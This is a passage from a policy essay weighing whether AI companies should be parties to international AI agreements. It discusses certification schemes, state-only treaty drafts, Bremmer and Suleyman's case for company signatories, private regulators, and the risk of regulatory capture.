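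5. Certified states may also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

Without being asked for its consent, a developer in an uncertified country then has to choose between losing its largest customers, moving, and pressing its own government to regulate it.

Trager and colleagues added an optional step to address a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually hurts the punisher too, so each government hopes that another will do it. If a state must write the trade bans into its law to be certified, punishment becomes automatic, and governments would have to act together to *prevent* it. But this also makes the agreement fragile, because if a state with a very large market left, others might follow, and the stronger version of the agreement could collapse into the weaker one or disappear.

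The main reason to certify countries rather than companies is secrecy. An inspector who understands a frontier model well enough to judge its safety may also learn how to build one, and few governments would let an international official leave with that knowledge. Under certification, each country's own regulators inspect its companies. National regulators can also act faster than a body like the IAEA, which refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the response becomes political. Small countries that cannot afford a regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them, though the state would still impose the legal penalties.

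Some evidence supports linking safety rules to trade. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their economic and social aims. But that research is titled *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, so the baseline for that comparison is low.

Jurisdictional certification is harder to enforce at the border than aviation rules, because a plane from a banned airline is easy to identify, but a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to design a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. The scheme also works best against countries that need access to other countries' markets and chips. It puts much less pressure on the United States, which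 has most of the leading developers and a huge domestic market. If the United States declined to seek certification, other states could enforce the rules only by cutting themselves off from many of the best models. In practice, the scheme depends on the consent of one or two governments almost as much as a company pledge depends on the consent of companies.

### States as gatekeepers

Governments have shown little sign of giving up control of international AI agreements. Michal Natorski, a political scientist at Maastricht University, examined AI negotiations up to mid-2025 and found that states had kept the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating the text and carrying it out. Companies, researchers and campaigners mostly took part in early consultations.

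In several cases, companies or outside experts contributed early on, and governments then decided the final text. At the OECD, an expert group that included people from industry drafted input for the 2019 recommendation on AI, and intergovernmental bodies then reworked and adopted it. Experts wrote the first draft of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics before governments negotiated the final version among themselves. Companies and civil society groups contributed to the preparatory work on the Council of Europe's convention, but the most sensitive negotiations took place behind closed doors at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public. For the Global Digital Compact, industry joined thematic discussions, but during the negotiation it only received updates and exchanged views on the drafts.

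Natorski drew on public documents, observation of meetings and a few interviews. These are good evidence of who did the drafting but weaker evidence of who supplied the ideas, and Natorski grants that industry may influence governments indirectly. The choice of cases also makes it more likely that the study would find states in charge, because the chapter uses a definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states. Natorski notes that companies adopted a pledge at the Seoul summit alongside the declarations of leaders and ministers, but treats it as clearly separate from what the states agreed. A reader could accept all of the findings and still think the company commitments were the more important result of Seoul.

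Recent treaty drafts also follow the older pattern. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and had "State Parties" promise not to develop AI beyond a set amount of computing power. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. It proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to stop, possibly for decades, the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

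The draft's first article forbids signatories from developing superintelligence or permitting others in their jurisdiction to work towards it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says this article follows Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that each party "shall prohibit and prevent all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". A company's obligations would therefore come entirely from its own government's law.

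Those obligations would be severe. Under the plan of Scher and colleagues, no one could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a threshold at which Trager and colleagues would only have required a licence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that many. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these could make the limits on computing power pointless. It would use intelligence agencies, power consumption records, whistleblowers and inspections to find hidden chips.

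It is hard to imagine a frontier company signing this agreement voluntarily. Supporters of state-only agreements argue that if the goal is to stop an industry from doing what it exists to do, the agreement cannot depend on that industry's consent. Scher and colleagues admit, however, that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A treaty between states avoids a veto by companies, but it still needs the consent of governments, in this case two rivals that do not trust each other.

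### Decisions made inside companies

Chesterman's two essays raise the most serious difficulty for this argument. *Silicon Sovereigns* proposes that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, more than between East and West or rich and poor countries. It compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army. Chesterman thinks today's companies have less economic and military power, but arguably more cultural and political influence. Outside the European Union, governments have hesitated to pass AI laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. When they have tried to apply existing competition or copyright law, the companies' lawyers have outclassed theirs.

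In his later essay, a review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Chesterman turns this into a criticism of writers on AI treaties, who explain at length why "we" need global rules but say much less about why the people who hold power would make them. He thinks states can still regulate markets and impose costs, but companies make many of the decisions that matter most. When UN members considered the matter at their Summit of the Future in 2024, he found "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution. Major changes in international institutions, he writes, usually follow a catastrophe, as the United Nations followed the Second World War, though the agreement to protect the ozone layer shows that states can sometimes move quickly.

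It does not follow from Chesterman's account that companies should have a place in the agreements, although others, including Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, have taken the companies' power as a reason to give them one. Companies make the important decisions in most regulated industries. Aircraft manufacturers choose what to build and drug companies choose which molecules to test, and governments regulate both without making them parties to treaties. A company's power to make such decisions is a reason to regulate it. The best evidence that governments are able to do so is the American export controls on advanced chips, which Chesterman accepts as proof that some states still have real power. The US government decided that certain foreign developers should not have the best hardware, and the companies that made and sold it had to comply.

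The same history shows that that power can be unreliable. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the controls to the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on chips. The state still had power over the companies, but a new government chose to use it differently. A treaty might make such reversals harder, because a state that changed its mind would be breaking a promise to other states.

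Export controls also give the state-centric view less support than it needs, because they keep technology from foreigners, often rivals, which is politically easy. The state-centric view requires governments to restrain their own leading companies, and Chesterman observes that large parts of the economy have come to depend on those companies' success. The United States has shown that it can stop a Chinese laboratory from buying chips, but it has not yet shown the same determination to stop an American laboratory from training a dangerous model, even though it would have the legal and physical means.

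The harder problem is that a government can't write a good safety standard without understanding the models it covers, though it can ban a product or withhold a chip without knowing much about them. Trager and colleagues faced this problem in their own scheme. They wrote that some useful standards may require knowledge of the most advanced methods, and they expected the standards body to stay in close dialogue with industry. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Even the most carefully designed agreement between states alone therefore involves companies in writing its technical rules, and leaves open what they should have to promise in return.

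## The case for having AI companies sign

Trager and colleagues expected industry to advise on technical standards but did not include it among the parties. That same summer, Ian Bremmer, head of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the developer Inflection AI, argued that companies should be parties. Bremmer and Suleyman's *The AI power paradox* (2023), the central text for this view, calls for companies to attend international summits and to be "signatories to any agreements on AI". Suleyman had a stake in this. Inflection had made the White House commitments in July, as the essay discloses, and it signed at Seoul the following May.

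### The argument in steps

Bremmer and Suleyman did not set their argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. A handful of private companies control what frontier models can do, who can use them and where.
2. Governments lack the knowledge to write good rules for these models, and they move too slowly to keep the rules up to date.
3. An agreement that leaves out those who control the technology will fail.
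4. Companies that help to make the rules are more likely to keep them.
5. Companies should therefore sign international AI agreements alongside states.

The claim about control was largely right about Western countries in 2023. Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* later illustrated it with the satellite internet that Elon Musk's company SpaceX supplied to Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022. Months later, Ukraine asked for coverage of Crimea so that it could attack Russian naval targets with submarine drones. According to Bremmer, Musk refused, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind. A government that relies on a private system has good reason to settle such questions with the company beforehand.

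But Bremmer and Suleyman made two concessions that weaken their case. They accepted that China's government may well control its AI companies, so their claim covers only part of the world. They also thought that cheap copies and open-source development might let many smaller developers overtake the leading firms. If that happens, an agreement signed by a few large companies would cover less of the technology every year. Their remedy was an international body with the authority to take down an extremely dangerous model, or to direct national authorities to do so. This would be a public power, and it would have to work against people who had not signed any agreement.

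On knowledge and speed, they quoted the American senator Ted Cruz, who said in June 2023 that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing", and pointed out that European rules for internet platforms had taken a decade or more to arrive. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the US Commerce Department bureau that enforces the export controls on chips has old computer systems and too little money, even though both parties in Congress support its work. Yet Ball also noted that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able experts, so governments can evidently acquire some of the knowledge they lack if they decide to pay for it.

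The weakest step in the argument is the one from companies' control of AI to the failure of agreements that exclude them. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that any structure excluding "the real agents of AI power is doomed to fail", but an agreement can exclude companies in two ways. It may not cover their conduct at all, in which case it probably would fail. Or it may cover them fully without asking for their consent, as the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues would. To show that the second kind must fail, one has to show that governments cannot compel companies. Governments' slowness and ignorance are evidence only that compulsion will be late and clumsy, which is a good reason to want the companies' promises in the meantime.

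In their essay, Bremmer and Suleyman offer more hope than argument that companies will keep rules they helped to make. They expected that involving companies early would create "a more collaborative culture" and reduce the need for harsh regulation later. In earlier waves of technology, they wrote, governments gave companies so much leeway that the companies overstepped, and regulators then reacted harshly. This history is at least as good a reason to make rules early as to make them jointly with companies.

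### The limits that Bremmer and Suleyman set

Bremmer and Suleyman would not give companies the same rights and privileges as states, because the world recognises states as acting for their citizens. Governments alone would handle some matters, and they would keep "final veto power over policy decisions" in every case. They would also have to guard against regulatory capture, though the essay does not explain how. Scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups would have seats too. The model for this mixed forum was the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with researchers and charities. It is a limited precedent because it promotes responsible practice and does not make international rules.

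They also did not think signatures were enough. They welcomed the White House pledges but called them no substitute for binding national and international regulation. They wanted rules that were easy to join and hard to leave, whereas the Seoul commitments are only easy to join.

Not all of the institutions that Bremmer and Suleyman proposed match the call for signatures, either. They proposed a scientific panel similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, an arrangement between the United States and China with a third party monitoring chips and data centres, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to respond to AI crises, based on the Financial Stability Board. The members of the Financial Stability Board are central banks, finance ministries and regulators. Large banks deal with it but do not belong to it. The new board would likewise "engage directly" with technology companies,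 which is much less than making them parties.

Other statements of the view had fewer qualifications. That same month, Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) called for major technology firms to have "a formal role in the rule-making process alongside governments". In December, Bremmer and Suleyman's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) said that governments should make companies "parties to international agreements", and conceded that this "may veer toward unprecedented". This shorter article mentions neither the veto nor the guard against capture. Companies cannot be parties under current treaty law, so the proposal either uses "parties" in its everyday sense or requires a new kind of instrument.

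### What a company's consent could add

The accountability argument for leaving agreements to states leads to the objection that a company represents no public, and that nobody chose OpenAI or Zhipu.ai to act for them. Bremmer and Suleyman granted that technology companies may have no democratic mandate, but answered only that governance would not work without them, which doesn't explain what gives companies the authority to take part.

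A better reply is that a company's consent is a promise about its own conduct, made by the organisation that decides that conduct. The promise is useful even though it adds nothing to the authority of the rule. Similarly, a builder can sign an undertaking about scaffolding without representing anyone else. That undertaking is useful because it is specific, carries the builder's name, and stops the builder from later claiming not to have known what was expected. On this reasoning, a company may sign for its duties without having a vote on what they are, and the states' veto fits this arrangement well.

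But the reply does not cover everything Bremmer and Suleyman wanted. They wanted companies "involved in—and bound by—the rule-making processes", and anyone who helps make rules for others is exercising authority over them. Seats for unions and scientists would bring in more interests, but those groups have no general mandate either. The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2023), writing in the same issue of the International Monetary Fund's magazine as the December article, proposed giving ordinary citizens a say in AI governance, including in international institutions. She cited an OECD report that found close to 600 exercises in citizen deliberation. Most of these experiments have been local and small, so nobody knows how well they would work globally.

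The accord that executives and President Trump signed in September 2026 raises the objection again. It provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, and governments of the global South could only watch, as Görgen (2026) complained in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. An elected president's signature gave Americans some representation, but it gave none to people elsewhere who use the same companies' models. One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox* drew a further conclusion from Bremmer and Suleyman's essay, that governments will need the ability to halt and steer AI development. A company's consent to be halted is worth much less if no government could halt it without that consent.

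### Four practical gains

Regardless of the general argument, a company's signature might bring governments four benefits: access to unreleased models, speed, technical detail, and reach across rival blocs. Some of these depend much more than others on companies actually signing.

Companies' signatures matter most for access to new models. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that frontier laboratories hold most of the insight into new models' strengths and weaknesses, which makes them "indispensable partners for states". A developer's home government can require access by law, but other governments may have no practical hold over the developer before its model goes on sale in their country. They can threaten to close their markets, but a small country's threat is not very credible, so a direct promise from the company may be its only way to see the model early.

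The promise has to specify what kind of access outside researchers would get. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explained in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that developers would hesitate because these researchers might copy a model's weights, use its outputs to train an imitation, or work out how to build another. But different research needs different access. People who design tests for dangerous capabilities can do much of their work by sending a model questions through an ordinary software interface. Those who study a model's internal workings need the weights, though they may not need the newest and most sensitive model. An agreement could therefore grant limited access to the latest models and deeper access to older ones. None of the texts from Bletchley Park or Seoul is this precise, and whether companies gave access in practice is a separate question.

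Speed is a weaker argument for company signatures than it first appears. The Seoul commitments came six months after Bletchley Park, while the EU's AI Act, already in draft when Bremmer and Suleyman wrote, was not due to apply in full until 2026. But the Seoul text was quick to produce because it was short, voluntary and mostly general, and states can produce texts like that quickly too. Adding companies may slow down work on detailed rules, since Ho and colleagues observed that setting standards tends to be slow, especially when many kinds of participant are involved. They suggested that smaller groups might deal with urgent risks first.

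Companies have an advantage in revising existing rules. Ball describes how "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run, fell outside legal thresholds that lawmakers had written before they appeared. A company can correct its own safety framework in a week, faster than any treaty can be revised, but it can weaken the framework just as quickly.

Companies have detailed technical knowledge, but this is a weaker reason to have them sign than it first appears. Ball lists tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security flaws, making models resist attempts to evade their safeguards, and watching for illicit use. Governments can learn about all of this by consulting companies, as the OECD did when it drafted its AI principles, and companies don't have to sign an agreement to give advice.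 Signing helps only if the agreement obliges companies to share information they would otherwise withhold.

A formal arrangement does help with one kind of information, safety findings. Companies that share these directly with competitors risk an antitrust investigation, so Ball argues that they need an intermediary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. A government or an independent organisation could also act as the intermediary, and the public might trust it more. Companies would have to agree to use it.

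The most interesting benefit of having companies sign is that developers from rival blocs can sometimes join the same agreement when their governments will not. Zhipu.ai and later two other Chinese developers accepted the Seoul commitments, although China did not join the parallel ministerial statement. This is evidence against the fear that rivalry will prevent all agreement on AI.

The value of their presence is harder to judge. Bremmer's 2025 essay *The Technopolar Paradox*, reprinted in TEW List's *The Clash of Governments and Big Tech*, describes even the largest Chinese technology firms as serving at the pleasure of President Xi Jinping. If this is right, Zhipu.ai could hardly have signed against Beijing's wishes, and Beijing could end its participation at any time. The signature would then let the Chinese government take part without committing itself. That may still be useful, since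 governments often explore an agreement through people they can later disown. But the state would be using the company, so the signature would not show that companies can bridge a divide by themselves.

The Seoul text also limits the gain. Under its disclosure terms, Zhipu.ai would report to the Chinese government and OpenAI to the US government, and nothing requires the two governments to share that information. The Chinese signatories did accept a common vocabulary of thresholds and frameworks, which could make a later agreement between the governments easier to write.

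The US and Chinese governments have since moved further apart. A 2026 Brookings briefing is titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, Bremmer (2026) saw the two countries heading for confrontation over AI. This divide makes a channel through companies more valuable, but it also makes it less likely that anyone can keep one open. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* finds that governments are moving to contain companies' power over digital infrastructure. A company under that kind of pressure has less freedom to make promises abroad.

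### Joint institutions and private certifiers

Ho and colleagues gave companies a different role in July 2023, a month before *The AI power paradox* was published. They described four possible institutions. Companies would be partners in several of them and have the largest part in two, but the paper did not propose that companies become parties to a treaty.

The *Frontier AI Collaborative* would be an international partnership between governments and industry to bring advanced AI to countries that the market serves badly. It could buy access from developers or pay them to build suitable systems. One precedent is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. The *AI Safety Project* would resemble CERN, the physics laboratory. It would bring leading researchers together to work on safety, give them a large supply of computing power,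 and get models through agreements with developers. Ho and colleagues worried that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building dangerous systems, and suggested that some researchers could work at both.

Ho and colleagues describe a standards body, the *Advanced AI Governance Organization*, that could include only governments or other members too, and could monitor compliance alone or with industry groups. They also describe a *Commission on Frontier AI* that would assess the science for governments, and they want its experts clearly separated from governments' political and economic interests.

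This division of labour seems more useful than a general call for signatures. A company that supplies a model to a safety laboratory has specific obligations to a specific partner, and both sides can tell whether it has met them. Supplying the model gives the company no say in the rules. Three of the plan's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and a fourth at OpenAI, so they were not disinterested, but they were frank about the commercial reasons why developers might refuse access. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that by March 2024 hopes for a single global AI institution had faded, and many people expected several overlapping ones. That suits an approach in which a company's role varies from one institution to another.

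Ball's proposal removes developers from rule-making. A legislature would set up a public commission to license private regulators, which must be independent of the AI industry. A developer could choose one of these regulators, meet its safety and security standards, and submit to an annual audit. In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for harm) when users misuse its models. It would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. If the commission found a regulator negligent, it could revoke its licence, and every developer under that regulator would lose protection at once. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid the most lenient regulator.

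Ball designed this scheme for the United States and saw no current path to global governance of AI. But he thought private governance was the most likely route to international cooperation in the long run, because private organisations "operate more readily across international lines than do governments". He gave no example, but the claim is plausible, since a certifier can open an office in Seoul without a treaty.

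Certification in one country would not earn a company the same reward in others. Only a legislature can grant protection from lawsuits, and an American statute would not stop a court in Brazil from hearing a Brazilian's claim, so each country would have to pass its own version. The scheme also needs a government behind the certifier that other governments trust, and it is hard to imagine China accepting the judgement of a body licensed in the United States, or the reverse.

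Ball adds to the case for company participation by explaining why a company would accept oversight and go on accepting it. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted leaving to carry a penalty but did not say who would impose it. In Ball's scheme, a company that leaves loses something valuable. The White House accord of 2026 has no such mechanism. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argued that such pledges will not slow anyone down until companies lose more from safety failures than they gain by racing ahead.

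### How Bremmer revised the picture

In 2021 Bremmer described three possible outcomes of the contest between technology companies and states. Companies might displace governments as the main powers in a global digital order, governments might reassert control in a technological cold war, or state dominance might give way altogether to a new order led by technology companies. His 2023 essay with Suleyman assumed that the companies were winning, at least outside China.

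By May 2025, Bremmer thought none of the three had come about. *The Technopolar Paradox* describes a world with two poles. In the United States, a few companies and their leaders increasingly shape national policy. In China, companies serve the goals of the Communist Party. Most other countries are under pressure to align with one or the other. In 2021, Bremmer had described Musk, Peter Thiel and others as hoping to make the state obsolete. He now saw them trying to take it over, partly because AI and other advanced technologies need state support to grow. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024, and then received wide authority over the federal government while still running his companies.

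The essay does not renew the call for companies to sign agreements, and its argument makes that call harder to defend. The 2023 proposal relied on companies and governments being separate. Companies would contribute their control of the technology, and governments would contribute public authority and a final veto. If a company's leaders help decide their government's position, that government's veto is a poor check on the company. Other governments can't easily provide that check either. Bremmer reports that they have grown reluctant to act against American technology firms for fear of US retaliation.

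Bremmer thought this arrangement might not be permanent. He noted that Musk was already planning to step back, and that the alliance between Trump and the technology industry might fray. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) had already rejected the idea that technology companies would replace states, and expected the two to cooperate and compete at the same time. Governments want control over AI infrastructure, but they also use privately owned infrastructure to govern. India, for instance, has declared that it must have its own "sovereign AI", while the American company Nvidia regards its chips as essential to any such plan.

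Mutual dependence of this kind is a more modest basis for company signatures than corporate sovereignty, and probably a sounder one. It means governments can offer companies contracts, electricity, legal protection and entry to markets in exchange for promises. It also gives companies strong reason to seek influence over the officials who grant these benefits.

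## The case that company participation invites regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler based a general theory of regulation on companies' incentive to influence officials. The state can compel people, which even the largest company cannot do, and Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries try to use that power for their own ends. As a rule, Stigler wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

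### Stigler's theory and the standard of proof

Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: money, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Money has the drawback that new firms will enter the industry to share it. Limits on entry avoid this problem, and Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek them.

One of Stigler's examples was road haulage. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and state governments were setting truck weight limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station. A truck that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000. Stigler compared limits across the states and found them looser where the average rail journey was longer, since trucks threatened the railways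 less on long routes. Limits were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better.

Stigler's article on economic regulation became the standard reference for regulatory capture, though it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

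Carpenter and Moss (2014) later called for better evidence in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complaining that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure without looking closely at what happened. Under their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, someone who alleges capture has to show that regulation repeatedly moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and brought it about.

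In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal regulator. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the Commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer expected them to.

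Defining the public interest is also a problem. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested looking for it in the statutes a legislature has passed. Capture then means that policy serves the industry instead of the statute's purpose, and it can range from weak to strong.

That test is hard to apply to the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul commitments, because neither was meant to carry out a statute. A critic needs another baseline, such as what governments would have asked for without the companies, which nobody can observe. The Seoul commitments also aren't regulation, so companies could capture them only in a looser sense, by persuading governments to accept the companies' own terms as adequate or by using those terms to keep stricter ones from becoming law.

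### Setting the agenda

The most direct research on how AI companies influence policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most for AI. Interviewees identified agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the companies' control of information in 9.

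These numbers are a good guide to what informed outsiders worry about, but they do not measure how well each method works. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that they had.

An industry sets the agenda when it influences which problems and solutions officials consider, often before anyone has drafted a rule. One interviewee thought this early stage was potentially the most important because it determines what a draft law will look like. Others worried that companies' own safety policies and the 2023 White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation by giving officials a ready-made approach. Wei and colleagues add that such self-regulation can often be beneficial.

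On 30 October 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals objected to its agenda in an open letter to Sunak. The signatories, who included Amnesty International, Mozilla and several international trade union confederations, called the summit a "closed door event" (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech*). They said it concentrated on speculative dangers from frontier systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted more attention to people who were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision, or being treated unfairly over a loan because of their postcode. They wrote that the communities most exposed to such harms should have an "equal seat at the table".

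The complaint about attendance is well founded. Civil society groups took part in the summit, but the signatories described the groups' involvement as "selective and limited", and Kate Bell of the TUC, the British trade union federation, said that unions had been denied proper representation. It is harder to show that the companies gained from the emphasis on extreme risks. Ministers who are discussing biological weapons have less time to discuss unfair dismissal, and a company may like people to think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. But the same emphasis led to calls for testing before release and for thresholds at which development must stop, which would burden frontier companies most. Wilson and others had also written about catastrophic risks from AI years before these companies had products to sell.

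Georg Riekeles, of the European Policy Centre, and Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute, had a different objection. In *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech* (2023), they used the turmoil at OpenAI that November to argue that the European Union should impose strict duties on large developers instead of relying on their goodwill. In the version the Guardian published, excerpted in the Open Markets Institute's *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, they described the testing agreement as entirely voluntary and said it gave powerful corporations "a privileged seat at the table". They thought the companies were promoting the idea that only their exclusive control of AI models could protect society.

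Inviting more participants to the summit would have partly satisfied the signatories of the open letter, but not Riekeles and von Thun, who wanted aggressive enforcement of competition law and tough obligations for dominant firms. They saw the companies' market power as the danger the summit should have addressed.

### Supplying expertise and writing standards

When governments rely on developers for technical advice, the advice can bias a rule in the developers' favor even if no one lies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics. A British policy expert said that such arguments turn a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a technical one that few can debate.

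Sometimes a company can decide a policy question simply because it controls the technology, without having to argue for its position. *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence* (Roberts, 2024) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would record who had been near whom, but Apple's and Google's systems restricted the Bluetooth signals that the apps needed. In May 2020 the two companies released software that solved the problem, but they required the data to stay decentralised, which prevented any authority from building a central database of infections. Britain and Germany accepted these terms after struggling to build effective apps of their own. France rejected them and built a separate app.

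The design protected privacy, and many people would say it served the public well. But Apple and Google had decided a question of health policy on which elected governments disagreed with them, and they did not need a seat at a summit to do it. Roberts concludes that large technology companies have a high degree of control over AI but lack strong "input legitimacy", meaning that the people affected have had little say in how the companies use that control.

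The important technical choices in an agreement on frontier AI would be which tests count, what results are alarming and which safeguards are good enough. Companies are sometimes the only outsiders who see how a government is making those choices. In 2026, according to an Axios report quoted by Techdirt, the White House showed staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies an overview of its new framework for evaluating advanced models, which it did not plan to publish. There may be sound security reasons for keeping such a document secret, but doing so meant that companies could object to the parts they disliked without independent researchers being able to point out what was missing.

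People also carry expertise and contacts between government and industry. Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter: Rishi Sunak, Senior Advisor, Anthropic PBC* noted that as prime minister he had been the "driving force" behind the Bletchley Park summit and had made many decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. His later job cannot show what influenced those decisions. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned a case more closely linked to a particular rule. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

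*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the view that public comments alone allow an industry to capture the information that regulators use. The study analysed 2,664 comments submitted to American agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law.

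But companies that can meet officials in private have less need to submit public comments. Wei and colleagues report that industry accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023. International summits have no equivalent of the American comment procedure, so outsiders have even less chance to see what companies asked for.

### Raising costs for smaller rivals

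The best-known form of capture follows from Stigler's point about entry. A large company supports strict rules because it can afford to comply and its smaller competitors cannot. This can happen even when the rules are good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: proving a drug safe and effective to the US Food and Drug Administration costs so much that established firms manage it far more easily than small ones, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

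AI rules could easily have the same effect. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted to require developers to prove that their systems were safe. One World Trust agreed, even if the requirement raised barriers to entry that favoured the largest companies. That trade-off seems defensible when the danger is severe, so a barrier to entry is not enough by itself to establish capture.

There is little sign that AI companies have been seeking such barriers. Only three of the 17 interviews in the study by Wei and colleagues mentioned using AI policy to affect competition. One economist thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Ball observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that would shut out competitors. He also expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from many groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers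 and the healthcare industry, some of which would want rules that hurt the AI companies.

A subtler version is more plausible. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require whatever the company already does. Complying would then cost the company nothing more, and its competitors would have to catch up.

The Seoul commitments could not have done this directly, because they imposed nothing on companies that did not sign. The danger would come later, if governments turned the signatories' practices into law for everyone. It would matter who takes part at that stage. In ordinary politics, according to Stigler's article, small firms often do better than their market share would suggest. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent.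 The small refiners were favored because they had political influence, which small AI companies are unlikely to have in talks between governments and a dozen or so leading developers.

### Forestalling law

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. A voluntary agreement suits companies that want this outcome, because it lets a government say it has acted without binding them.

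In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) explain how safety research could help forestall law. They use the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways a company can use technology to reduce the burden of law: designing a product so that an existing law does not apply to it, and influencing future law. Yew and Judge put tests of dangerous capabilities in the second group. Companies tie these tests to "if-then" commitments, under which a model that reaches a given level of capability must have matching safeguards.

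According to Yew and Judge, companies then claim that the tests are rigorous enough for the public to rely on a company's commitments, but that the science behind them is too young for binding law. These claims reinforce each other. Companies conclude that governments should pay for more research, which makes the tests look more rigorous and the voluntary system more adequate. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one. They cite a 2023 submission in which OpenAI asked governments to help mature the "nascent" practice of evaluation, and a 2024 letter on the California bill SB 1047 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the young state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

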